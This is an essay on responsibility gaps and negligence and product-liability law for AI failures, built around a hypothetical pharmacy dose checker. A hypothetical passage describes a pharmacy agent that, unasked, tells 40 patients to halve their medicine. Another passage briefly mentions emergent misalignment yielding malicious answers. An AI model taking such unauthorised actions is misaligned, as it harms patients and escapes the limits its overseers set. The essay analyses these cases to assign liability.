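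Several people can also share responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ferry was poorly designed. It was hard to work out how much responsibility each person bore, but that doesn't mean nobody bore any. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility as a solution for opaque medical systems.

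Sharing blame helps when several parties each did something slightly wrong. The model developer may have described the model's limits vaguely, the supplier may have tested too few abbreviations, and the chain may have ignored an early complaint. But if all of them took reasonable care, there is no blame to share.

### When everyone was careful

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a responsibility gap could occur. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate the risks and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. The engineer couldn't have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but is still to blame for being so careless. A gap is therefore plausible only when nobody acted carelessly or maliciously. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to specify what people could do blamelessly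 with an autonomous machine but not with an ordinary one.

This also answers the worry that responsibility gaps would encourage firms to be careless. If carelessness is still blameworthy, firms still have a reason to avoid it. (They have less reason if opacity makes carelessness hard to prove, but that is a problem of evidence.)

Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that it is inconsistent to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, just as it is inconsistent to accept that a calamity has happened but deny that it was bad. This dispute is mostly about words, because Königs could call the same cases "harms for which nobody is to blame", and how much they matter would still be an open question.

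Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that engineers can't "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, so it is unfair to call them careless for failing to. An ordinary robot might do harm by malfunctioning, but an autonomous one can "unexpectedly function" and do harm because it decided to. Champagne argues that its decisions have no causal connection to its makers. That seems wrong, because the robot would have harmed nobody if they had not built and released it. The objection also doesn't help the dose checker's supplier, because Champagne means autonomy in a sense close to free will, which no robot yet has. Champagne recommends holding the people who release such robots answerable for them, which is very close to tracing.

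Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The philosophers Simpson and Müller had pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have a standard of reasonable care for bridges, but with AI the dispute is over whether anyone can set one. Without a standard, it means little to say that only careless developers are to blame.

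Their objection also applies to Königs, but it doesn't establish as much as Matthias's argument requires. Some conduct is careless by any standard, such as releasing the dose checker without testing it on real pharmacists' notes. It is harder to say whether 60,000 tests were enough or the supplier should have run 200,000. People may disagree about whether the supplier is to blame in such a case, but that uncertainty doesn't mean that nobody is to blame.

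### What is missing if nobody is to blame?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's (2022) summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if someone can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If nobody can, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, he argues that the demand to blame someone is mistaken, so nothing is missing.

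This is persuasive about blame, because it is unfair for a patient to insist that somebody be punished for an error nobody could have prevented. But the patient may also want an explanation, an apology or a promise that the supplier will fix the checker, and these demands can be reasonable even if nobody did anything wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap, of which Matthias discussed only the first in this table.

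| Gap | What is missing | Example with the dose checker |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every firm has a good excuse for the double dose |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The pharmacist can't tell the patient why the screen showed 300 milligrams |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital uses the checker, but the supplier won't disclose how it works |
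| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The supplier's engineers think that patient safety is the chain's concern |

They trace these gaps partly to opacity and learning, but also to long chains of firms, trade secrets and poor training. They point out that bureaucracies and companies can create gaps without any learning system. Sub-postmasters using Horizon, for example, could not get a proper explanation of their shortfalls from the program, even though people had written it by hand.

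A sceptic could reply that only the culpability gap is a case of nobody being responsible. In the others, people often have responsibilities and fail to meet them. If the supplier's engineers think patient safety isn't their responsibility, they are wrong, and others can criticise them for it. The public hospital could refuse to buy a system whose supplier won't explain its errors. The other gaps may do more harm than the culpability gap, but they don't support the idea that unpredictability excuses everyone.

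Someone could also volunteer to answer for a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. The supplier's chief executive could promise to investigate every overdose, apologise for it and pay for the treatment. This would give patients much of what they want, but making the promise does not make a careful chief executive guilty. Whether the supplier should have to pay when it is not at fault is a separate question, and legal rules on this vary.

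### Could a gap be a good thing?

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some decisions are tragic, because whatever a person chooses, they fail to meet a real moral demand. For example, a doctor might be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Even if the doctor has good reasons for the choice, the other patient's death can trouble the doctor for years.

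People cope with tragic decisions by pretending they aren't tragic, handing them to somebody else, or making them and living with the result. Danaher thinks that handing some of them to a machine could be less harmful than any of these, because no other person has to bear the burden. That works only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice in the way the doctor would have been. Danaher does not claim that delegating to machines is always good, and accepts that some designs could make the burden heavier.

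The main difficulty is that somebody has to decide how the machine will allocate treatment. If a hospital lets a program allocate ventilators, its managers have to approve a rule that favours younger patients, or one that doesn't. They may feel less distress than a doctor at the bedside, but they have still made a tragic decision, and it affects many more patients. The hospital could also spare the doctor the decision without AI, by drawing lots.

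Danaher's argument also does nothing to excuse the dose checker's errors. Doubling a patient's dose doesn't satisfy any competing moral demand.

### Agents that act on their own

Language-model agents illustrate Matthias's argument better than lifts do. Porter and colleagues observe that models with access to tools can pursue complex goals independently over long periods. Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its checker with an agent that reads prescriptions, orders stock and sends messages to patients. One medicine runs short, and the agent tells 40 patients to take half their usual dose until the next delivery. Nobody told it to do this or thought to test for it.

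The Cambridge chapter's version of tracing relies on the kinds of accident being limited. A self-driving car can crash in a limited number of ways, but an agent that can write to anyone about anything can cause harm in far more ways than its developer could list. It may also act too quickly for anyone to supervise, which is why Matthias and Sparrow both expected human supervision to become impractical. People can't blame the agent itself either, if Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems are not moral agents because they "cannot choose not to act as they do".

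But somebody at the chain gave the agent permission to message patients, and could have required a pharmacist to approve any message about a dose or allowed only standard reminders. The less a firm knows about what an agent might do, the more reason it has to restrict what the agent can do, so a firm that says it had no idea the agent could do something may be admitting that it was careless.

A responsibility gap is still possible. If the chain had let the agent send only reminders to collect a prescription, and the agent had somehow worded them to mislead patients, it would be hard to blame anyone the first time. It would be easier to blame the chain if it happened again, because by then the chain would have known about the problem.

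### Randomness, learning or opacity?

Randomness contributes little to Matthias's argument, as applying it to a very simple program shows. Suppose a programmer adds a line to the rule-table version of the dose checker. Before each answer, the program uses electronic noise to toss 20 virtual coins, and it doubles the dose if they all land heads. The chance of this is 1 in 2^20, or about 1 in a million, so two million answers a year would include about two overdoses.

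Nobody can predict or control a particular outcome, as with Hilbert's dice, but the programmer is still to blame because they knew what the program could do and how often it would do it. Matthias is therefore wrong to dismiss statistical knowledge.

The language-model version of the checker, if made fully repeatable, makes no errors by chance. It also learns nothing after release. Matthias's argument is stronger here than for the coin program, because the supplier may not know which wordings make the checker double the dose. But the supplier can test the checker for as long as it likes before release, and the pharmacists will use the same model it tested. The supplier's ignorance excuses only the errors that reasonable testing would have missed. The same limit applies to the supplier of a large hand-written program with a timing fault.

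If the checker also kept learning from pharmacists' notes, last month's tests might be a poor guide to today's model. This case fits Matthias's argument best. Even so, the supplier chose to leave the learning on, and could have frozen the model or tested each new version before using it.

Responsibility therefore depends mostly on whether people could have known what kinds of harm a system might do. Opacity and learning after release make this harder to know, but randomness alone does not. Matthias treats knowledge and control as if they disappeared together, but the coin program's author knows the risk despite having no control over each outcome. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

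### Whom do people blame in practice?

People don't necessarily blame the people or machines that philosophers think they should. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

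Participants were evidently willing to blame a machine, even though most philosophers think machines can't deserve blame. The result also suggests that a careless user can draw attention away from a faulty system. But people reading short stories may judge differently from people involved in a real accident. The stories also described mistakes that were easy to identify, so we can learn little from them about how people would react to an opaque system whose error nobody could explain.

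*Explanations and Trust* (Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, 2023) looks more directly at unexpected behaviour, examining how it affects people's trust in a robot partner. Trust is different from blame, though. A pharmacist might stop relying on the dose checker after one strange answer without thinking that anyone had done wrong.

A real jury faced a similar question in a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, so it accepted much of this argument, although Rane says it found the argument unconvincing. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, which most people would blame him for in any car.

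## When is an AI failure foreseeable in the law of negligence?

A patient who sues in negligence over a double dose has to prove four things: that the defendant owed the patient a duty to take care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was not too remote, meaning it was of a kind for which the law makes careless people pay.

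In negligence, a firm owes a duty only to people it could foresee harming, has to guard only against dangers it could foresee, and pays only for kinds of harm it could foresee. Foreseeability does not affect causation, which depends on whether the claimant would have escaped injury if the firm had been careful.

Pharmacists owe their patients a duty of care. The dose checker's supplier has never met the patient, but that has not ruled out a duty since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty if nobody has a reasonable chance to examine the product before it reaches them. The pharmacist does examine every dose, but that is a weak argument against the supplier owing a duty if the pharmacist has no practical way to spot a wrong one. *You could be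 liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of software that reads medical scans. The Taskforce thinks the developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The leading case on remoteness is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. and Morts Dock & Engineering Co. Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. In 1951 the ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another ship. Hot metal from the welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

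Under an older rule, a careless defendant had to pay for all the damage that directly resulted, however surprising. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule and held that the operator did not have to pay for the fire. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, as it did, but fire was a different kind of damage.

The same fire damaged two other ships, whose owners sued separately and won in 1966. The Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had had good reason not to argue this, because if the fire was foreseeable, they had been careless to let their welders carry on. So the same fire was found unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other because the evidence differed. That should worry anyone suing an AI developer, because most of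 the evidence about what the developer could have known is probably in the developer's own test records.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy exploring inside knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning him. The lower court rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned. Lord Reid called the lamp a known source of danger that "behaved in an unpredictable way" (judgment on BAILII).

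Lord Reid's phrase would describe the dose checker rather well. But another 1963 case, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, had the opposite outcome. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The cover made little splash, but a minute or two later it broke down chemically, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Nobody had known that the material could react like this. The Court of Appeal asked whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen" (judgment on BAILII) and rejected the claim.

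These two decisions are hard to reconcile, as the title of an Australian case note, *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, suggests. Both victims suffered burns, and burns were foreseeable in both places. The results differ because the judges described the harm at different levels of detail. The factory in *Doughty* should have lost if the kind of harm was "burns from hot liquid", but it won because the court treated a chemical eruption as a different danger from a splash. The different results might be justified because the lamp's danger was common knowledge and the cover's was unknown.

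### A wrong dose and a malicious answer

Suppose the checker doubled the dose because the pharmacist typed "renal impairment" instead of "weak kidneys", and the supplier did not know that this wording caused errors. The harm is still an overdose from a miscalculated dose, which is what the supplier tests for. A court that followed *Hughes* would almost certainly call that harm foreseeable, as it would if the checker had mistaken pounds for kilograms.

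A case would be closer to *Doughty* if the supplier had fine-tuned the model on pharmacy texts that contained some bad advice, and a pharmacist who asked the checker a personal question was harmed by following its malicious answer. If this happened before researchers reported emergent misalignment in 2025, the supplier could argue that nobody in its position knew that narrow training could have such an effect. By late 2026 the argument would probably fail, because courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known when they acted. A supplier that keeps selling an old model therefore has to keep up with what researchers discover about it.

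A claimant can rely on *Hughes* only after showing carelessness. In that case, the workers had been careless in leaving the lamps and the open manhole unattended. The dose checker's supplier can foresee that about 100 patients a year will get a wrong dose, but foreseeing this isn't a breach of duty. The patient has to name a precaution that a reasonable supplier would have taken and that would have prevented the overdose.

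This explains an apparent conflict between *Hughes* and the Taskforce. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. Under *Hughes*, the manner is not supposed to matter, but it can matter at the earlier stage because people don't take specific precautions against failures they can't imagine. A patient who complains that the supplier never tested the phrase "renal impairment" has to show that a reasonable supplier would have thought to test it.

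The patient can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the supplier should have taken a general precaution, such as a separate program that recalculates every dose from the written rule. That program would catch the error whether it came from an odd phrase, a confusion of units or a cause nobody ever identifies. If a reasonable supplier would have installed it, it does not matter that the model failed in a surprising way.

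### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for deciding which precautions a reasonable person takes. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

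Suppose the checker makes 100 errors a year, and one in ten causes a loss of 20,000 euros. The expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 200,000 euros a year. A recalculation program that costs 50,000 euros a year and stops 80% of the errors would prevent 160,000 euros of that loss. The supplier would be careless not to install it, because it saves more than three times what it costs.

| Errors a year | Expected loss (euros) | Loss the program prevents (euros) | Worth 50,000 euros? |
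|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 160,000 | Yes |
| 40 | 80,000 | 64,000 | Yes |
| 30 | 60,000 | 48,000 | No |
| 10 | 20,000 | 16,000 | No |

The program pays for itself if the checker makes more than about 31 errors a year, or 1 in 64,000 answers. It would still leave 20 of the original 100 errors, two of them harmful, with an expected loss of 40,000 euros. A second safeguard that also cost 50,000 euros would not be worth buying even if it worked perfectly. The supplier could therefore take every precaution the formula requires and still injure two patients a year, neither of whom could win a negligence claim.

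The formula uses a failure rate, which suppliers can estimate by testing, so no one needs to know which answers will be wrong or why. It would give the same result for a rule table with an undiscovered bug if the bug caused as many errors.

A supplier that has tested too little is in a worse position. If its only evidence is 3,000 tests without an error, it can't rule out almost 2,000 errors a year, and so an expected loss of nearly 4 million euros. It would struggle to convince a court that a 50,000-euro program was not worth the money. Testing is itself a precaution, and it is cheap when a computer can check the answers against a written rule.

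The supplier might argue that the checker already prevents 300 errors a year compared with pharmacists working alone. That is a good reason to sell the checker, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the recalculation program, because the formula compares using the checker without the program to using them together.

English judges usually weigh the same things without calculating, along with the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball injured a woman in the road outside the ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again, but the House of Lords held that the risk was too small for the club to have been careless. When the Privy Council decided the second case about the Sydney fire, it added that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk without a good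 reason, such as the expense of removing it, and spilling oil had no benefit that could justify the risk. A judge might also object to treating a patient's death as a sum of money, and require more care than the formula would when an error could kill someone.

### Do learned systems defeat the test?

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who later became a California judge, imagined networks of programs from many different makers. The programs would interact, change as they ran and occasionally produce "pathological" results that no one had designed. Karnow argued that a court would find no one who should have foreseen such a result. He proposed replacing the search for fault with an insurance scheme that would certify the programs and pay for the harm.

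This was mostly speculation in 1996, but networks of agents now fit the description much better than the dose checker does. If the pharmacy chain's ordering agent negotiates with a wholesaler's agent and they leave a hospital without insulin, each firm can truthfully say that its own agent worked well in testing. Even so, a shortage is a very familiar kind of harm in the medicine trade. It would be much harder to show which precaution either firm should have taken.

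In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst makes a different argument, about people who use AI to help them make decisions. Doctors might use a system because it finds patterns they can't see, but then they also can't see when it has gone wrong. They can foresee that it will sometimes make mistakes, but they can't act on this in a particular case except by ignoring the tool or redoing its work. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have acted differently, and in these users' position a reasonable person may have done the same thing.

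Selbst is right about the pharmacist, who sees one wrong answer in 20,000 and has no warning which one it is. The *Bolam* test in English law strengthens the point. Under it, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. If careful pharmacists generally rely on checkers like this one, a pharmacist who does the same has probably met the standard. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the equivalent case of a clinician who reasonably relies on a wrong output. The clinician will argue there was no breach, and the patient will then have to consider suing the firms that developed or supplied the tool.

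The pharmacy chain has a weaker defence than the pharmacist because its managers had months to choose a checker, ask for test results and decide whether to pay for recalculation. Selbst's argument is strongest for a user who has seconds to judge a single output, and much weaker for the organisation that put the user in that position.

The third argument, in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, is more about who did what than about what anyone could foresee. Mukherjee and Chang describe modern AI agents as stochastic (their behaviour involves chance), dynamic (they change as a user interacts with them) and adaptive (they adjust to new situations). They argue that these properties mix human and machine contributions so thoroughly that a court can't separate them. They therefore propose to stop tracing causes in such cases and make firms pay without proof of fault.

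Mukherjee and Chang compare AI agents with image generators. An image generator will predictably produce a picture, although nobody can predict exactly what the picture will look like. An agent is less predictable because it also chooses what to do. A research agent asked for a report on the cost of cutting emissions might decide on its own to write about the ethics of adapting to climate change.

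Like the image generator, the dose checker has only one kind of output, in its case a dose, even when it is wrong. Its supplier can therefore list the main kinds of harm in advance. The chain's agent, which can order stock and write to patients, could cause many more kinds. But under *Hughes*, a court can describe a kind of harm fairly broadly. If the agent tells 40 patients to halve their medicine, the court could describe the harm as patients being harmed by wrong instructions, which is foreseeable for any agent allowed to message patients. A judge who preferred the approach in *Doughty* could describe the event more narrowly, as an agent inventing a rationing policy, and decide that it was not foreseeable. In practice, the choice of description may matter more than anything about the technology.

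### What "unpredictable" leaves out

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Daria Kim (2023) of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition argues that the word "unpredictable" has misled people about liability. European policy documents use it, along with "autonomous" and "black box", as a reason to doubt whether existing law can cope. Kim replies that people choose the data, algorithms, statistics and software engineering that make up a machine-learning system, and that the relationship between its input and output is "known, objective and deterministic". On this view, people cause harm through AI, and the real difficulty is that so many of them contribute.

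Kim warns that the wrong description may cause lawmakers to underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm, and courts to let a defendant off even though its conduct led to the output.

"Known" goes too far. The dose checker's supplier can calculate what the model will produce for any given note, but doesn't know which notes lead to a double dose. "Deterministic" also doesn't describe a model that samples its answers, unless the random seed counts as part of the input. Kim's conclusion still holds, because the supplier chose the training data, the tests and the safeguards whether or not it could predict the output, and a court examines those choices for carelessness. But Kim's point about the number of contributors is less reassuring for the patient than it sounds. If eight firms each contributed a little to the error, the patient may find it as hard to prove a case against any of them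 as if the system really were unpredictable.

Rane accepts that AI is unpredictable, but says it is much less so for developers, who can test a system, than for users, who tend to expect it to behave like a person. The law of negligence can easily accommodate this difference, since it asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, and a developer's position includes the ability to test. For example, foreseeability in the cases about the Sydney fire depended on the knowledge expected of a ship's engineer.

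Rane's "paradox" is that developers have little reason to use this advantage. Thorough testing creates a record of known failures that an injured person's lawyers can later show to a jury, and a developer can avoid creating that record by not testing. In principle, not testing shouldn't protect the developer, because courts consider what a defendant ought to have known as well as what it did know. In practice, a patient who wants to show that testing would have revealed the error has to pay an expert to test the model, which the developer may have since withdrawn.

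Rane would therefore have courts presume against using AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a representative sample of real uses, and making the data and code available for checking. Judges would also ask whether a person could override a bad decision. This approach would reward developers for testing instead of punishing them. But the presumption seems too broad for a case like the dose checker, which makes a quarter as many errors as pharmacists working alone.

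### The Taskforce's statement

The most detailed treatment of these questions in English law is the Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, which is about 130 pages long. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided giving opinions on what the law should be. The statement has no legal force, but courts may well follow it. The Taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, and English courts have cited and followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions about cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

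The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The January draft, as summarised in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, explained that an autonomous system can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. It listed three signs of this:

- an unpredictable relationship between input and output
- opaque reasoning between the two
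- a limited ability of the user to control the output

This definition differs from the EU's, which depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output. Taken literally, the phrase about outputs that nobody determined in advance might even cover a hand-written lottery program, which isn't opaque. But the wording matters much less than it does under the AI Act, because the Taskforce applies the ordinary law of negligence rather than proposing a special rule for whatever counts as AI. It sees "no conceptual reason" why that law can't cover AI failures.

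A particular AI output can be unpredictable even when the kind of act is foreseeable. The Taskforce, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" have the same effect as in *Hughes*. A developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence claim just by arguing that AI is unpredictable by definition and so its failures are never foreseeable.

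According to Whittaker, the Taskforce concludes that careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It concludes that developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

For the dose checker, this puts most of the risk on the supplier, which built the tool for one purpose and so can't claim that it didn't know how people would use it. The pharmacy chain may share the liability if it chose the checker without asking how well it worked. The Taskforce thinks a professional would probably be negligent to use a new system without investigating it properly, or without any oversight of its output. But HSF Kramer notes that the draft also makes a concession that, because AI is hard to predict and explain, courts may limit how much checking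 they expect of professionals, or may decide that a professional shouldn't have used AI for the task at all.

Professionals also risk liability by avoiding AI. In the Taskforce's example, a radiologist fails to use a system that is good at finding tumours. If competent radiologists would have used it, the patient may have a claim. A pharmacy chain that refused to buy any dose checker could eventually face similar claims if evidence showed that pharmacists made four times as many errors without one.

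The treatment of general-purpose models is the least convincing part. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that such models have so many uses that it may be difficult to show that any particular one was foreseeable. This is true of unusual uses, but medical use is not unusual. OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid them to make medical decisions about a person based on its models' output, so the company must have anticipated this use and could not call it unforeseeable. The ban may still help the company, since it warns users and suggests that the company took some care.

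Mandagere describes the Taskforce's position more favourably to claimants, saying it allows that model developers may owe a duty when foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. Mandagere connects this with *Raine v OpenAI*, an ongoing California case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to seek help. If that is correct, it is some evidence of care, but it also suggests that OpenAI had foreseen such conversations. The dispute would then be about whether the safeguards were good enough.

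*Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026) gives a similar example for application developers, who may well be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how the chatbot responds to questions about self-harm. Such a chatbot can say almost anything, so its outputs are far less predictable than a dose, but the harm is foreseeable because the developer chose to market it to teenagers.

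The Taskforce suggests that a developer that has sent out updates to fix safety problems may be more likely to have taken on a duty to the people affected. This could discourage care, because the dose checker's supplier might decide it is legally safer to stop fixing problems. A&O Shearman thinks the danger is small, because a supplier that holds back a fix risks both injuring more people and breaching any duty that a court finds it had anyway. That seems right for the dose checker, whose supplier would probably owe patients a duty even if it never sent an update.

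The Taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous agents. According to A&O Shearman, it accepts that courts may struggle to hold the providers of these agents liable without developing the law further. Karnow made a similar point thirty years earlier, but he wanted to replace the search for fault, while the Taskforce expects judges to solve the problem gradually.

### What California's statute removes

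California Civil Code section 1714.46 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It preserves every other defence and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

If the patient sues the dose checker's supplier in California, the supplier cannot deny responsibility on the grounds that the model acted by itself. It can argue that it tested the model on 60,000 realistic notes and that no reasonable firm would have expected this error. It can also argue that the pharmacist ignored a warning on the screen. The same rule applies to the pharmacy chain because it used the AI.

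The argument was probably weak even before the statute barred it. AI systems can't be sued, so a court that accepted it would have left the injured person with no one to sue. Lawyers would have had to present the AI's behaviour as an intervening event that relieved the supplier of responsibility. In California, an intervening event generally does that only if it was unforeseeable, which defendants can still argue. A supplier's lawyer could therefore still make most of the old argument without saying that the AI acted autonomously.

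The statute does change what the supplier has to show. A defence that the model acted autonomously would excuse careful and careless firms alike, because it is true of every output of every agent. A supplier that argues instead that no reasonable firm would have expected the failure will face questions about what it tested, what it found and what other firms were doing, which it will have trouble answering if it was careless.

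Defendants also have less room to argue that a harm was unforeseeable than it may seem. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), a car left a Los Angeles road and struck a man in a telephone booth after the door jammed as he tried to get out. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the harm foreseeable to the companies responsible for the booth, because they only had to be able to foresee its general character, a car hitting a booth beside a busy road. That is much the same rule as in *Hughes*, and a supplier that sells a dose checker would struggle to convince a California jury that a wrong dose was not the general kind of error it could have foreseen.

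The statute creates no new liability, and the patient still has to prove that the supplier was careless and that its carelessness caused the overdose. The statute's definition of AI, like the EU's, depends on inference, so it may not cover the rule-table version of the checker. In theory, the supplier of that version could still plead that its table of rules caused the harm autonomously, though a judge seems unlikely to accept that argument.

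## Is a wrong output a product defect?

A patient who sues in product liability has to prove that the dose checker was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Unlike in negligence, the patient doesn't have to name a precaution that the supplier should have taken.

The modern rule comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man on the forehead. California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, so that the cost of injuries from defective products would fall on the firms that sell them. A firm can spread that cost across all its customers. If the supplier installs the recalculation program, the remaining errors cost patients an expected 40,000 euros a year. That is 20,000 euros for each of the two patients who are hurt, but only 2 cents per answer when spread across two million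 answers.

Makers don't have to pay for every injury their products cause. A sharp knife is not defective merely because it cuts a cook. Most of the argument is therefore about what counts as a defect, and this is hard to decide for learned systems because nearly all of them are sometimes wrong.

### Three kinds of defect

US law divides product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect affects every unit, and usually means that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, which the maker must pay for however careful it was. Liability for design and warning defects depends on what was reasonable, so it is often close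 to negligence.

A wrong dose resembles a manufacturing defect in that the supplier intended 150 milligrams and the checker returned 300. But unlike a cracked bottle, the checker that injured this patient is identical to every other copy. According to Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, an article on German and European law, the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner would limit manufacturing defects in software to faulty copies, such as a corrupted installation. Lerch is less sure, because code that departs from its specification resembles a part that the factory made differently from its blueprint.

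If a court accepted that comparison, the missing row in the rule table would be a manufacturing defect, and the language model's wrong dose might be one too. But suppliers write their own specifications. If this supplier specified only 99.99% accuracy, a checker that errs once in 20,000 answers would meet the specification even when it doubled a dose.

Most claims about learned systems will therefore be about design. Courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually because the maker could have made it safer at a reasonable cost. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed injured people to use either test. It also held that once an injured person shows that the design caused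 the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The same court later limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. A patient could fairly say that anyone would expect a dose checker to follow the dosing guide. But few people have a settled expectation of how reliably an AI agent should read a supplier's email.

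### Infected blood and artificial hips

Two English cases suggest different ways to treat a product that usually works. Both applied the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that between 1% and 3% of the blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that every infected bag was defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it made no difference whether the blood service could have avoided the infection.

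The dose checker's supplier likewise knows that about 1 answer in 20,000 is wrong, but not which ones. If courts treated wrong answers like infected bags, the supplier would have to compensate all ten patients the checker injures each year.

*Gee v DePuy* (2018) was about metal hip joints that had failed early. Any artificial hip can fail, so the judge didn't treat each failure as proof of a defect. The patients had to show that this hip was significantly more likely than comparable ones to need replacing within ten years. They couldn't, so they lost. If courts treated the checker like a hip, injured patients would win only if its failure rate was too high.

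The hip is a better comparison for the dose checker than the blood is, because each bag of blood is a separate product, while all the checker's answers come from one product. But even a small failure rate can be unacceptable. Brakes that failed once in 20,000 stops would fail about every 400 days for a driver who braked 50 times a day, and no court would call them safe. People expect more of brakes than of hips, and they probably expect a dose checker to be more like brakes.

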